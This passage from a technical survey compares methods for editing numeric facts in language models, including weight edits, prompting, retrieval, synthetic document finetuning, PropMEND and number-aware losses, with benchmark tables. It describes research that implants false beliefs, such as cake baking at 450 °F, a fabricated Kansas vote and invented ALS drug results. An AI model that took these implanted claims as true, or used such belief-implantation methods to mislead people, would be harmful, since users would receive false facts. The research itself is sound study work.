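Gao and colleagues kept only the ReCoE questions that both Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B had answered correctly before editing. This left 1,408 questions, including just 50 on aggregation and 87 on subtraction. The table shows Qwen3's percentage accuracy, first when it answered directly and then when it reasoned step by step.

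| Method | Superlative | Comparative | Sorting | Counting | Aggregation | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 11.1 → 3.4 | 41.1 → 11.9 | 19.6 → 8.5 | 21.7 → 16.3 | 28.7 → 17.3 | 37.5 → 16.1 |
| MEMIT | 10.7 → 4.6 | 46.3 → 9.7 | 17.1 → 7.2 | 24.9 → 13.1 | 26.0 → 13.3 | 44.4 → 19.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 19.3 → 8.0 | 58.4 → 26.1 | 33.3 → 17.4 | 48.7 → 20.0 | 45.3 → 18.0 | 51.7 → 23.8 |
| In-context editing | 21.9 → 19.9 | 65.5 → 66.9 | 64.6 → 62.9 | 60.1 → 63.7 | 54.0 → 55.3 | 52.9 → 50.2 |
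| Stories, direct questions | 60.8 → 54.0 | 70.4 → 69.8 | 61.9 → 61.2 | 64.7 → 60.9 | 64.9 → 60.7 | 77.4 → 72.0 |
| Stories, multi-step questions | 70.2 → 64.0 | 86.9 → 81.0 | 78.7 → 73.2 | 76.5 → 71.7 | 84.0 → 80.0 | 83.1 → 81.6 |

Despite its name, in-context editing here trains the model's weights, using text the model generated with the new fact in its prompt. The fact is not in the prompt during testing. The last two rows of the table differ only in the training questions. "Direct" questions ask for the edited fact in many wordings, while "multi-step" questions require the model to use it. The table shows the versions trained only on final answers.

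Multi-step questions raised average accuracy from 65.5% to 78.9% when the model answered directly. The stories also helped, as the full method reached only 71.2% with bare facts in their place. When the model reasoned step by step, training on the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers raised accuracy from 73.6% to 78.1% with stories, but accuracy fell to 7.6% with bare facts. In the bare-fact case, the teacher's reasoning included remarks that the user wanted it to use a supplied fact even if it conflicted with reality, and Gao and colleagues think the student learned to treat the fact as a temporary instruction.

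The results for Llama 3.1 70B are similar. AlphaEdit averaged 43.2% without reasoning and 23.6% with it, and the full method 77.9% and 75.4%.

The gains on sums are large but come from a test of only 50 aggregation questions, where the gap between 54% and 84% is 15 questions. The model is instructed to write training questions that combine the new fact with general knowledge, with no mention of sums or rankings, so practice on exactly these tasks may not explain the gains. The counts in ReCoE are small, so it is still unclear whether the method would work for a seven-digit population.

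### Rules that connect entities

An editor can work out the consequences of an edit first and write them into the model along with the main edit, instead of training the model to work them out. Most research on this uses RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, who say it doesn't aim to cover every possible ripple effect in Wikidata. Date of birth is the closest to a numeric relation among the examples they give.

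In 31.9% of the RippleEdits test questions on propagation, the answer appears word for word in the edit, according to *PropMEND* (2025), so a model can succeed by copying. Copying doesn't work for most numeric consequences. After the edit to C, the right answers include "second", "2.45 million" and "32.7%", none of which appears in "C has 800,000 people".

Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, derive consequences with explicit rules. They searched Wikidata for chains of relations that often connect the same two entities as a single relation does. Someone's country of nationality, for example, is often the country of the city where they were born. This produced 3,120 candidate rules, and a language model then judged which ones usually hold. A finished rule looks like this:

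$$(S, \text{father}, O) \rightarrow (S, \text{mother}, O.\text{spouse})$$

If an edit changes Alice's father to Carol, the system queries the model for Carol's spouse. If the model outputs "Mary", the system edits Alice's mother to Mary in the same batch. With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this method raised the RippleEdits score for logical consequences from 18.6% to 58.7%.

The rules that Dong and colleagues illustrate all lead from one entity to another, and the rule format can't express the consequences for the three cities. C's rank and the total are

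$$\text{rank}(C) = 1 + \#\{X : p(X) > p(C)\}, \qquad T = \sum_X p(X)$$

where p is population and X ranges over the cities. Both need the populations of all the cities at once, together with a comparison or an addition, while a rule follows one chain and has no symbols for either operation. The chain also ends at the number. Carol has a spouse, but Wikidata stores no further facts about 800,000. Nor can a rule add the difference between the new and old values to the total, because S and O stand for the subject and the new object, and the old object has no symbol.

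The edit's effects on other cities are even harder to express. B drops to third place because its population lies between C's old and new figures. Wikidata has no relation that connects B to C on this basis, and a different edit to C might not affect B.

The format can handle some edits that have more than one possible consequence. If an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, they should have the same father, but either Alice's or Carol's could change. ChainEdit writes out both possibilities and lets the user choose. When a total is fixed, however, the lost 200,000 people could be divided between A and B in far too many ways to list.

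Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), the newest of these systems, also needs exactly one new target object for each related fact, so the user would have to decide on A's and B's new populations before the edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* describes how JNO uses logical rules to find related facts and plans all the changes together, with a separate set of facts to protect. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 72.1% on logical consequences, compared with 63.1% for the best earlier method.

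An ordinary program could calculate the rank, total and shares and pass the results to the editor, but no study seems to have tried this. Writing these results into the weights might still fail, since the edits to C's population, rank and share would have nearly the same key but need three different values. With ChainEdit's extra edits, MEMIT's success on the main edit fell from 99.8% to 90.0% on Llama 3. Dong and colleagues attribute this to several edits sharing a subject, and a version of MEMIT designed to handle that case reached 98.2%. The number of edits would also be a problem, because in a country with 300 cities, changing one population changes all 300 shares of the urban total.

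*RIPPLECOT* (2024), which uses worked examples in the prompt to propagate edits, lists questions about "several parallel facts" among the scenarios that future datasets should cover. Questions that require ranking or adding values are of this kind.

### Recall or calculation

If a model still gives 2.25 million as the total after the edit to C, it might have recalled C's old population or memorized the total. An answer of 2.54 million would look more like a mistake in adding the new figures. The benchmarks count all three errors as failures, so evidence about which is most common comes from comparing conditions.

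Results on superlative questions suggest that models recall the answers rather than work them out from the edited values. With the facts in the prompt, Hua and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model scored 71.8% on these questions, its best result for any kind, so it could work out the new answers. After QLoRA it scored 4.6%, almost its worst. Superlatives were also the hardest kind for every method in the table of 2026 results, with or without step-by-step reasoning. One likely reason is that texts often mention the largest city in a province, so a model can memorize that answer separately. Another is that ROME and MEMIT tie an edit to the subject's name, which appears in "Is C larger than B?" but not in "What is the second-largest city?"

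Step-by-step reasoning usually helps with calculation, and before editing it raised the 33-billion-parameter Tülu model's accuracy on sums from 6.5% to 41.3%. After editing with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, it lowered accuracy on all six kinds of question in the 2026 study. It also lowered accuracy when Gao and colleagues asked for edited facts from MQuAKE, a set of facts about entities, even though these questions required no calculation. After AlphaEdit, Qwen3 gave the new fact 97.6% of the time when it answered directly but only 35.5% of the time when it reasoned first. These edits therefore often fail once the model writes something else before the answer.

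An edited model sometimes produces the new fact and then rejects it. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the model stated the false marriage it had learned, called it "fictional" in its reasoning and reverted to the original fact. They attribute this to implausible edits. Changing a city's population from 600,000 to 800,000 would seem less implausible, although a model could still reject the new figure because it conflicts with the original one.

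Results across model sizes support the same conclusion. Larger Tülu models were better at using facts in the prompt, but not at using facts added by training. From 7 to 33 billion parameters, the average score with facts in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning rose from 31% to 55%. When QLoRA training had added the facts, the average score stayed between 11% and 14%.

The problem also occurs with longer texts. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that after editing with COIN, an existing method, Qwen2.5 reproduced the edited passages almost perfectly but had a hit rate of only 35% on questions about single facts in them. The paper's addition raised the hit rate to 48%.

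A sum also requires facts that nobody edited. If a model recalls each of three populations correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, it recalls all three correctly only 51% of the time. Dong and colleagues tested the effect of missing facts by adding the unedited fact that a question depends on to the prompt. Without any rules, this raised Llama 3's score on multi-step questions from 33% to 68%, but its score on logical consequences only from 19% to 33%.

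Models can also fail to calculate with edited values. When the edited facts were in the prompt, even the 33-billion-parameter Tülu model got only 47% of sums and 35% of differences right, on questions it had answered correctly with the true facts. It may have calculated badly, repeated a memorized answer or ignored the prompt. Gao and colleagues changed the weights of newer models instead, and these models scored 84% on sums and 83% on differences. This shows that newer models can add and subtract small edited counts when they are trained to use the new facts.

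Larger numbers leave more room for errors in calculation. CRAFT tests models on long figures from Chinese economic statistics. With the edits in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored nearly perfectly on the edited values, but less than half as high on the difference between two of them. Most of those errors must have occurred after recall. Failed recall explains more of the results for the small counts in ReCoE, but even if an editing method fixed recall, the model might still get totals of seven-digit populations wrong.

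Asking the edited model to state each of the three cities' populations and then the total could separate recall errors from calculation errors. Recall failed if the model writes 600,000 for C instead of 800,000, and calculation failed if it writes 800,000 but adds wrongly. Listing the cities also makes the model write C's name, which may trigger the edit, so a model that passes could still fail when asked only for the total.

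## Ways to set a value other than a triple edit

Putting New York City's census count before the question can make a model answer with that figure without changing its weights. Other options are to train the model on thousands of documents that use the figure, to learn an update that targets the figure's consequences, or to change how the model handles numbers in general. Researchers have tested these options in such different ways that the results are hard to compare.

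### Supplying the value with the question

A person can put the value in the prompt by writing "The population of New York City is 8,804,190" before the question, or a program can fetch the figure from a database and insert it. Search tools do the same with whole web pages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model only has to copy the digits, so this is the easiest way to get them exactly right, as the near-perfect scores on CRAFT's edited values suggest.

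The weights still hold the old value, though, and the model sometimes gives that instead. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often. They looked for a value, typically a date, that appeared both in a model's answer and in the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. A model that then gives the false value took it from the passages, and one that repeats the original relied on memory. With dates moved by 18 to 40 years, the share of answers from memory was 1.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 13.3% for Qwen2.5 14B and 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also depended on the size of the change:

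| Change in the date | Qwen2.5 7B, answers from memory (%) | Qwen2.5 14B, answers from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

Population updates are usually small, so the top row is probably the best guide to them. All the new dates were false, and a model should resist a date that is two centuries off, but a true correction of that size would be just as implausible given its training data.

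Reversions are hard to spot because the answers usually cite a passage. In the four models with at least three billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory did so, although no passage still contained the old value. In an early version of the test, Abbas and colleagues had changed the text of the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. Even one leftover copy of an old figure can therefore lead a model to give it instead of the new one. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5 14B gave both the passage's value and the one from memory, with a warning that the source seemed wrong.

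An older test used quantities as well as dates. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, multiplied drug doses, sports records and figures from news stories by factors from 0.1 to 10. The further a document's value was from a model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. For the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg and the correct one was 30 mg. It adopted the document's value when that was 30 or 45, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. In another case, its own answer was 1975 and the document gave 1987, but it wrote 1977, which matches neither and which a reader could not recognize as a mixture of the two.

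Published reversion rates vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a study in which models kept the memorized answer 47% of the time with one in which they followed the supplied text 96% of the time. It attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. The first study only swapped a name in an existing passage, while the second used fluent text written to support the new answer. The paper also cites a study with 50 to 100 passages per question, where models answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time. However, Abbas and colleagues found no clear difference between one passage and ten.

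Copying a supplied value is also easier than working with it. *Task Matters* (2025) found that a conflict between the text and the model's memory lowered accuracy on every kind of task except those that required no knowledge, even when the instructions told the model to use only the text. This fits the much weaker results for differences in CRAFT and sums in ReCoE.

When the value comes from a web search, the model also has to choose among several. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave 13 models questions with changing answers. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% correctly with search and 48.6% without. The published percentages imply a set of only about 144 questions. To diagnose the failures of the two best models, they repeated the questions with only the pages that contained the answer, then with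 the other search results added back. The main problem was that the models had found the right evidence but other pages misled them, for example with outdated information or answers to a slightly different question. A search for New York's population could return 8,336,817, 8,804,190 and 8,584,629, each correct for its own date.

After a figure in a database is corrected, the values derived from it can remain out of date. *MemShift* (2026) tested this with an external memory that a language model maintains. After a definition changed, the model correctly re-derived few of the dependent values, while exact recomputation got nearly all of them right. This suggests storing a city's population and having a program calculate its density and rank each time they are needed.

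A fact in the prompt can also change answers to questions about other facts. Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026), in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, put single CounterFact edits before questions about neighbouring facts. Llama 3 8B preferred the correct object in 89% of cases without the edit and 49% with it. IKE, which adds 32 worked examples showing when to use the new fact, raised the figure to 84%, but its prompts averaged 959 tokens for Qwen2.5 7B.

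Youssef and colleagues replaced the examples with special tokens that surround the edit and are trained to have the same effect. With these tokens, Llama 3 scored 89% on neighbouring facts, and the prompts for Qwen2.5 7B shrank to 58 tokens. The training took more than 15 hours, and they calculate that the method would make up for this after about 398,000 questions. With 100 other edits in the prompt, Llama 3's score on neighbouring facts fell from 90% to 75%. CounterFact contains no numbers, so nobody knows whether putting one city's population in the prompt would shift the answers for similar cities towards that number.

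### Training on documents that use the new value

Synthetic document finetuning starts from a description of a world in which the new fact is true. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and the target model trains on them as if they were ordinary text. This training updates the target model's weights without needing to locate the fact in them.

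Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with prompting and AlphaEdit. For each of 24 false facts, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Several of the facts have a number at their centre:

- Bakers heat the oven to 450 °F for cakes (the usual temperature is 350 °F).
- Honeybees defending their colony fly faster than 80 miles per hour.
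- The bedrock under Antarctica would rise by 15 metres a year if the ice sheet collapsed.
- Kansas voters removed abortion protections by 52% to 48%.

Other facts have numbers among their details, such as the 650,000 residents of a third main island of New Zealand.

The tests require much more than repeating the fact. For the cake temperature, one test is to write code for a smart oven, and another is a question about safety rules in bakery kitchens. A third kind of test is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions. For example, estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment involves how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

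Models trained on documents and prompted models both used the implanted facts in all three kinds of test, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. When another model argued against the fact over four turns, prompted models often gave it up, but trained models mostly kept it unless it was absurd. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one example, Qwen3 32B's reasoning included both 350 °F and 450 °F and described 350 °F as the common advice, but the model still chose 450 °F.

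AlphaEdit's task here was harder than in its usual tests because it had to insert a whole story as a series of short edits. Slocum and colleagues found it difficult to compress claims such as the Kansas margin into a subject and an object without losing the context. AlphaEdit's poor results are therefore weaker evidence of how well it can change one plain number.

None of these tests measures whether the model learned the exact value. A judge model classified each answer by whether it fit the false world better than the true one, and the analysis left out ambiguous answers. An answer of 440 °F would presumably count as a success. This method is reasonable for measuring belief, but it would not distinguish 8,804,190 from 8.7 million.

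The Fermi estimates are even less informative about precision. One test implanted a theory that traders favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, then asked for the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The trained model estimated $66 million and the prompted model $23 million, and both mentioned the theory. The AlphaEdit model estimated $23.4 million without using it. The theory doesn't determine any of these figures, so the judge had to rely on the surrounding text. A better numeric test would ask, for example, how many hospital beds New York needs at a fixed rate per person, because the new population would determine the answer.

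Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts produced them. Paraphrases of a single description were enough for direct questions, but diverse documents did much better on questions about the fact's consequences. The background stories that improved answers about sums in ReCoE have a similar purpose, but that method also trains directly on questions that use the fact.

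Belief in a fact usually emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Writing all 40,000 documents for a fact cost about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5 or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, excluding training. That is expensive for a single population figure and prohibitive for the thousands that change each year. Plausible facts are easier to implant, which helps with such updates. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained around 60% of the variation in success on most measures.

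Training on so many documents about one thing also makes a model bring it up too often. Slocum and colleagues, for example, implanted favourable trial results for a drug against the nerve disease ALS. When asked how US regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases in general, the model cited the drug's 37% reduction in functional decline. Mixing web pages into the training data and starting each synthetic document with a special marker made such mentions less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

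In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid a separate training run for every fact. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact inside a tag. A user can then put an unfamiliar fact in the tag, and the model should use it like a fact learned in training. On simple questions, the share of answers that used such a fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

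On Fermi estimates, this model used most kinds of fact nearly as often as models trained separately on each one, but it gave in more easily when a user objected. It was better at distinguishing real things from invented ones, an ability the separately trained models had partly lost. That loss is a more worrying side effect than mentioning a drug too often, because it affects facts unrelated to the change.

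Again, the scores don't measure precision. One implanted fact is that physicists announced the Higgs boson with a mass of 122.5 GeV/c², when the real value is about 125. The statement includes the phrase "significantly lower than the actual measured value", which reveals that the number is wrong. Another fact moves Canada's capital to the Himalayas, and the matching Fermi question asks for its height above sea level, so any typical Himalayan altitude would fit the false world.

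### Learning an update from its consequences

Training on documents relies on the model to work out the consequences of a fact. *PropMEND* trains a second network to produce updates that have the right consequences. It extends MEND, whose network starts from the gradient for one new fact, meaning the direction in which ordinary training would move the weights. MEND's network learns from rewordings of the fact. The one in PropMEND learns from questions about its consequences, with the loss

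$$L = -\frac{c}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde W}(a_i \mid q_i) \;+\; D_{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here W and W̃ are the weights before and after the update, and the q_i and a_i are P questions and answers that follow from the new fact. The second term keeps the answer to an unrelated question x from changing, and c balances the two terms. Once trained, the network needs only the sentence that states the fact. For example, if that sentence names a new prime minister, the updated model should be able to say which party the prime minister belongs to.

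The main test used Llama 3.2 1B and RippleEdits. The table gives separate percentage scores for consequences whose answer a model can copy from the new sentence and for those whose answer it can't.

| Method | Consequence, answer in the sentence | Consequence, answer not in the sentence | Fact that should not change, answer not in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 11.6 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| Ordinary training on the sentence | 76.0 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
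| MEMIT | 22.5 | 12.7 | 21.4 |
| Sentence in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 35.4 |

The middle column of scores matters most for quantities. PropMEND does much better there than the other weight changes, but only as well as putting the sentence in the prompt, and it still gets more than three quarters of the answers wrong. Accuracy on facts that should not change also rose, from 27.7% to 35.4%, so the updates seem to have made the model better at this kind of question in general, which may explain part of the gain.

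The learned updates also work best on facts like those in the network's training. In a second test, the new facts linked invented people to real places, such as someone born in the United States who later lived in South Korea. Accuracy on the consequences of these facts was 64.0% when the relations and entities resembled those in training, but 17.7% in the hardest test, where they were unfamiliar.

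The paper reports no separate results for numbers. The new facts in its examples link entities, and numbers appear only in facts the model should already know, such as the prime minister's year of birth. One could train the network on comparisons and sums instead, but it would need training examples of many kinds of numeric consequence, and the loss would still treat every wrong numeral alike.

### Losses and encodings that take distance into account

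Some researchers change how a model reads and writes all numbers, so that 8.80 and 8.81 are closer to each other than either is to 3.20. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNum*, split each number into a sign, whole-number digits and a fraction. A small network turns these parts into one vector that the language model reads in place of the usual tokens, and separate outputs predict the parts of an answer. The training loss is

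$$L = \alpha L_{\text{sign}} + \beta \sum_i (1 + 0.2i)\,L_{\text{digit } i} + \gamma\,(\hat f - f)^2$$

where i counts digits from the units upwards, f is the correct fraction and f̂ the predicted one. The constants α, β and γ balance the terms.

If New York's population is written in millions, as 8.804190, an answer of 8.80 has a squared error of 0.00419², or about 0.00002. The old value, 8.336817, has a squared error of 0.467², or about 0.22, which is roughly 12,000 times as much. An ordinary token loss doesn't penalize an answer less for being numerically closer.

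The digits, however, still have an ordinary token loss. Higher digits count more, but the ten-thousands digit has only 1.8 times the weight of the units digit, even though an error there is 10,000 times as large. The fraction term also fails near whole numbers. If the correct value is 8.99 and the model predicts 9.01, the fractions are 0.99 and 0.01, so the squared error is 0.96, more than four times the squared error for New York's old population.

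For numbers in the input, GeoNum avoids this problem by placing the fraction on a circle:

$$\phi(f) = (\cos 2\pi f,\ \sin 2\pi f)$$

On the circle, 0.99 and 0.01 are only 0.13 apart. The digit entries don't change smoothly with the number, although Jin and colleagues argue that their whole encoding does. Each digit's entry includes the lower digits as a decimal part, so the hundreds entry is 9.999 for 1999.9 and drops to 0 for 2000.

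GeoNum improves arithmetic. With Llama 3.2 3B, 52% of answers to additions of long decimals were within 0.1% of the correct value, compared with 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. On a set of deliberately difficult problems, 45% of GeoNum's answers were that close, compared with 39% after ordinary fine-tuning, but ordinary fine-tuning produced more answers within 5% (82% against 74%). The tests only used numbers below 100,000, and for a number as large as New York's population, an error of 0.1% would be about 8,800 people.

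All these problems give the model the numbers it needs, so they don't test whether it can recall a city's population or whether someone can edit the figure it has stored. Better number prediction might still help with editing, because an edit could target one numeric output instead of a series of tokens. A distance loss could also guide shifts along numeric directions, which so far move a value up or down without setting it to a specific number. No study seems to have shown that either approach would make a single stored fact easier to edit.

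### The four approaches compared

A dash means that no measurement seems to exist.

| Approach | Exactness | Consistency | Side effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the prompt or looked up | 99.8% on CRAFT's edited values; 5–9% of answers revert after small date changes | 43% on differences in CRAFT; often abandoned under challenge | Score on neighbouring facts falls from 89% to 49% with a bare fact (names only) | 58 to 959 tokens per question |
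| Synthetic documents | – | Used in tasks and rough estimates; mostly survives challenge | Unprompted mentions; weaker sense of what is real | $16 to $80 per fact for 40,000 documents, plus training |
| PropMEND | – | 22% on consequences not in the sentence (not scored separately for numbers) | No loss on facts that should not change | One network trained on 3,686 examples, then one update per fact |
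| Number-aware losses and encodings | – | – | – | A new number encoder and further training of the model |
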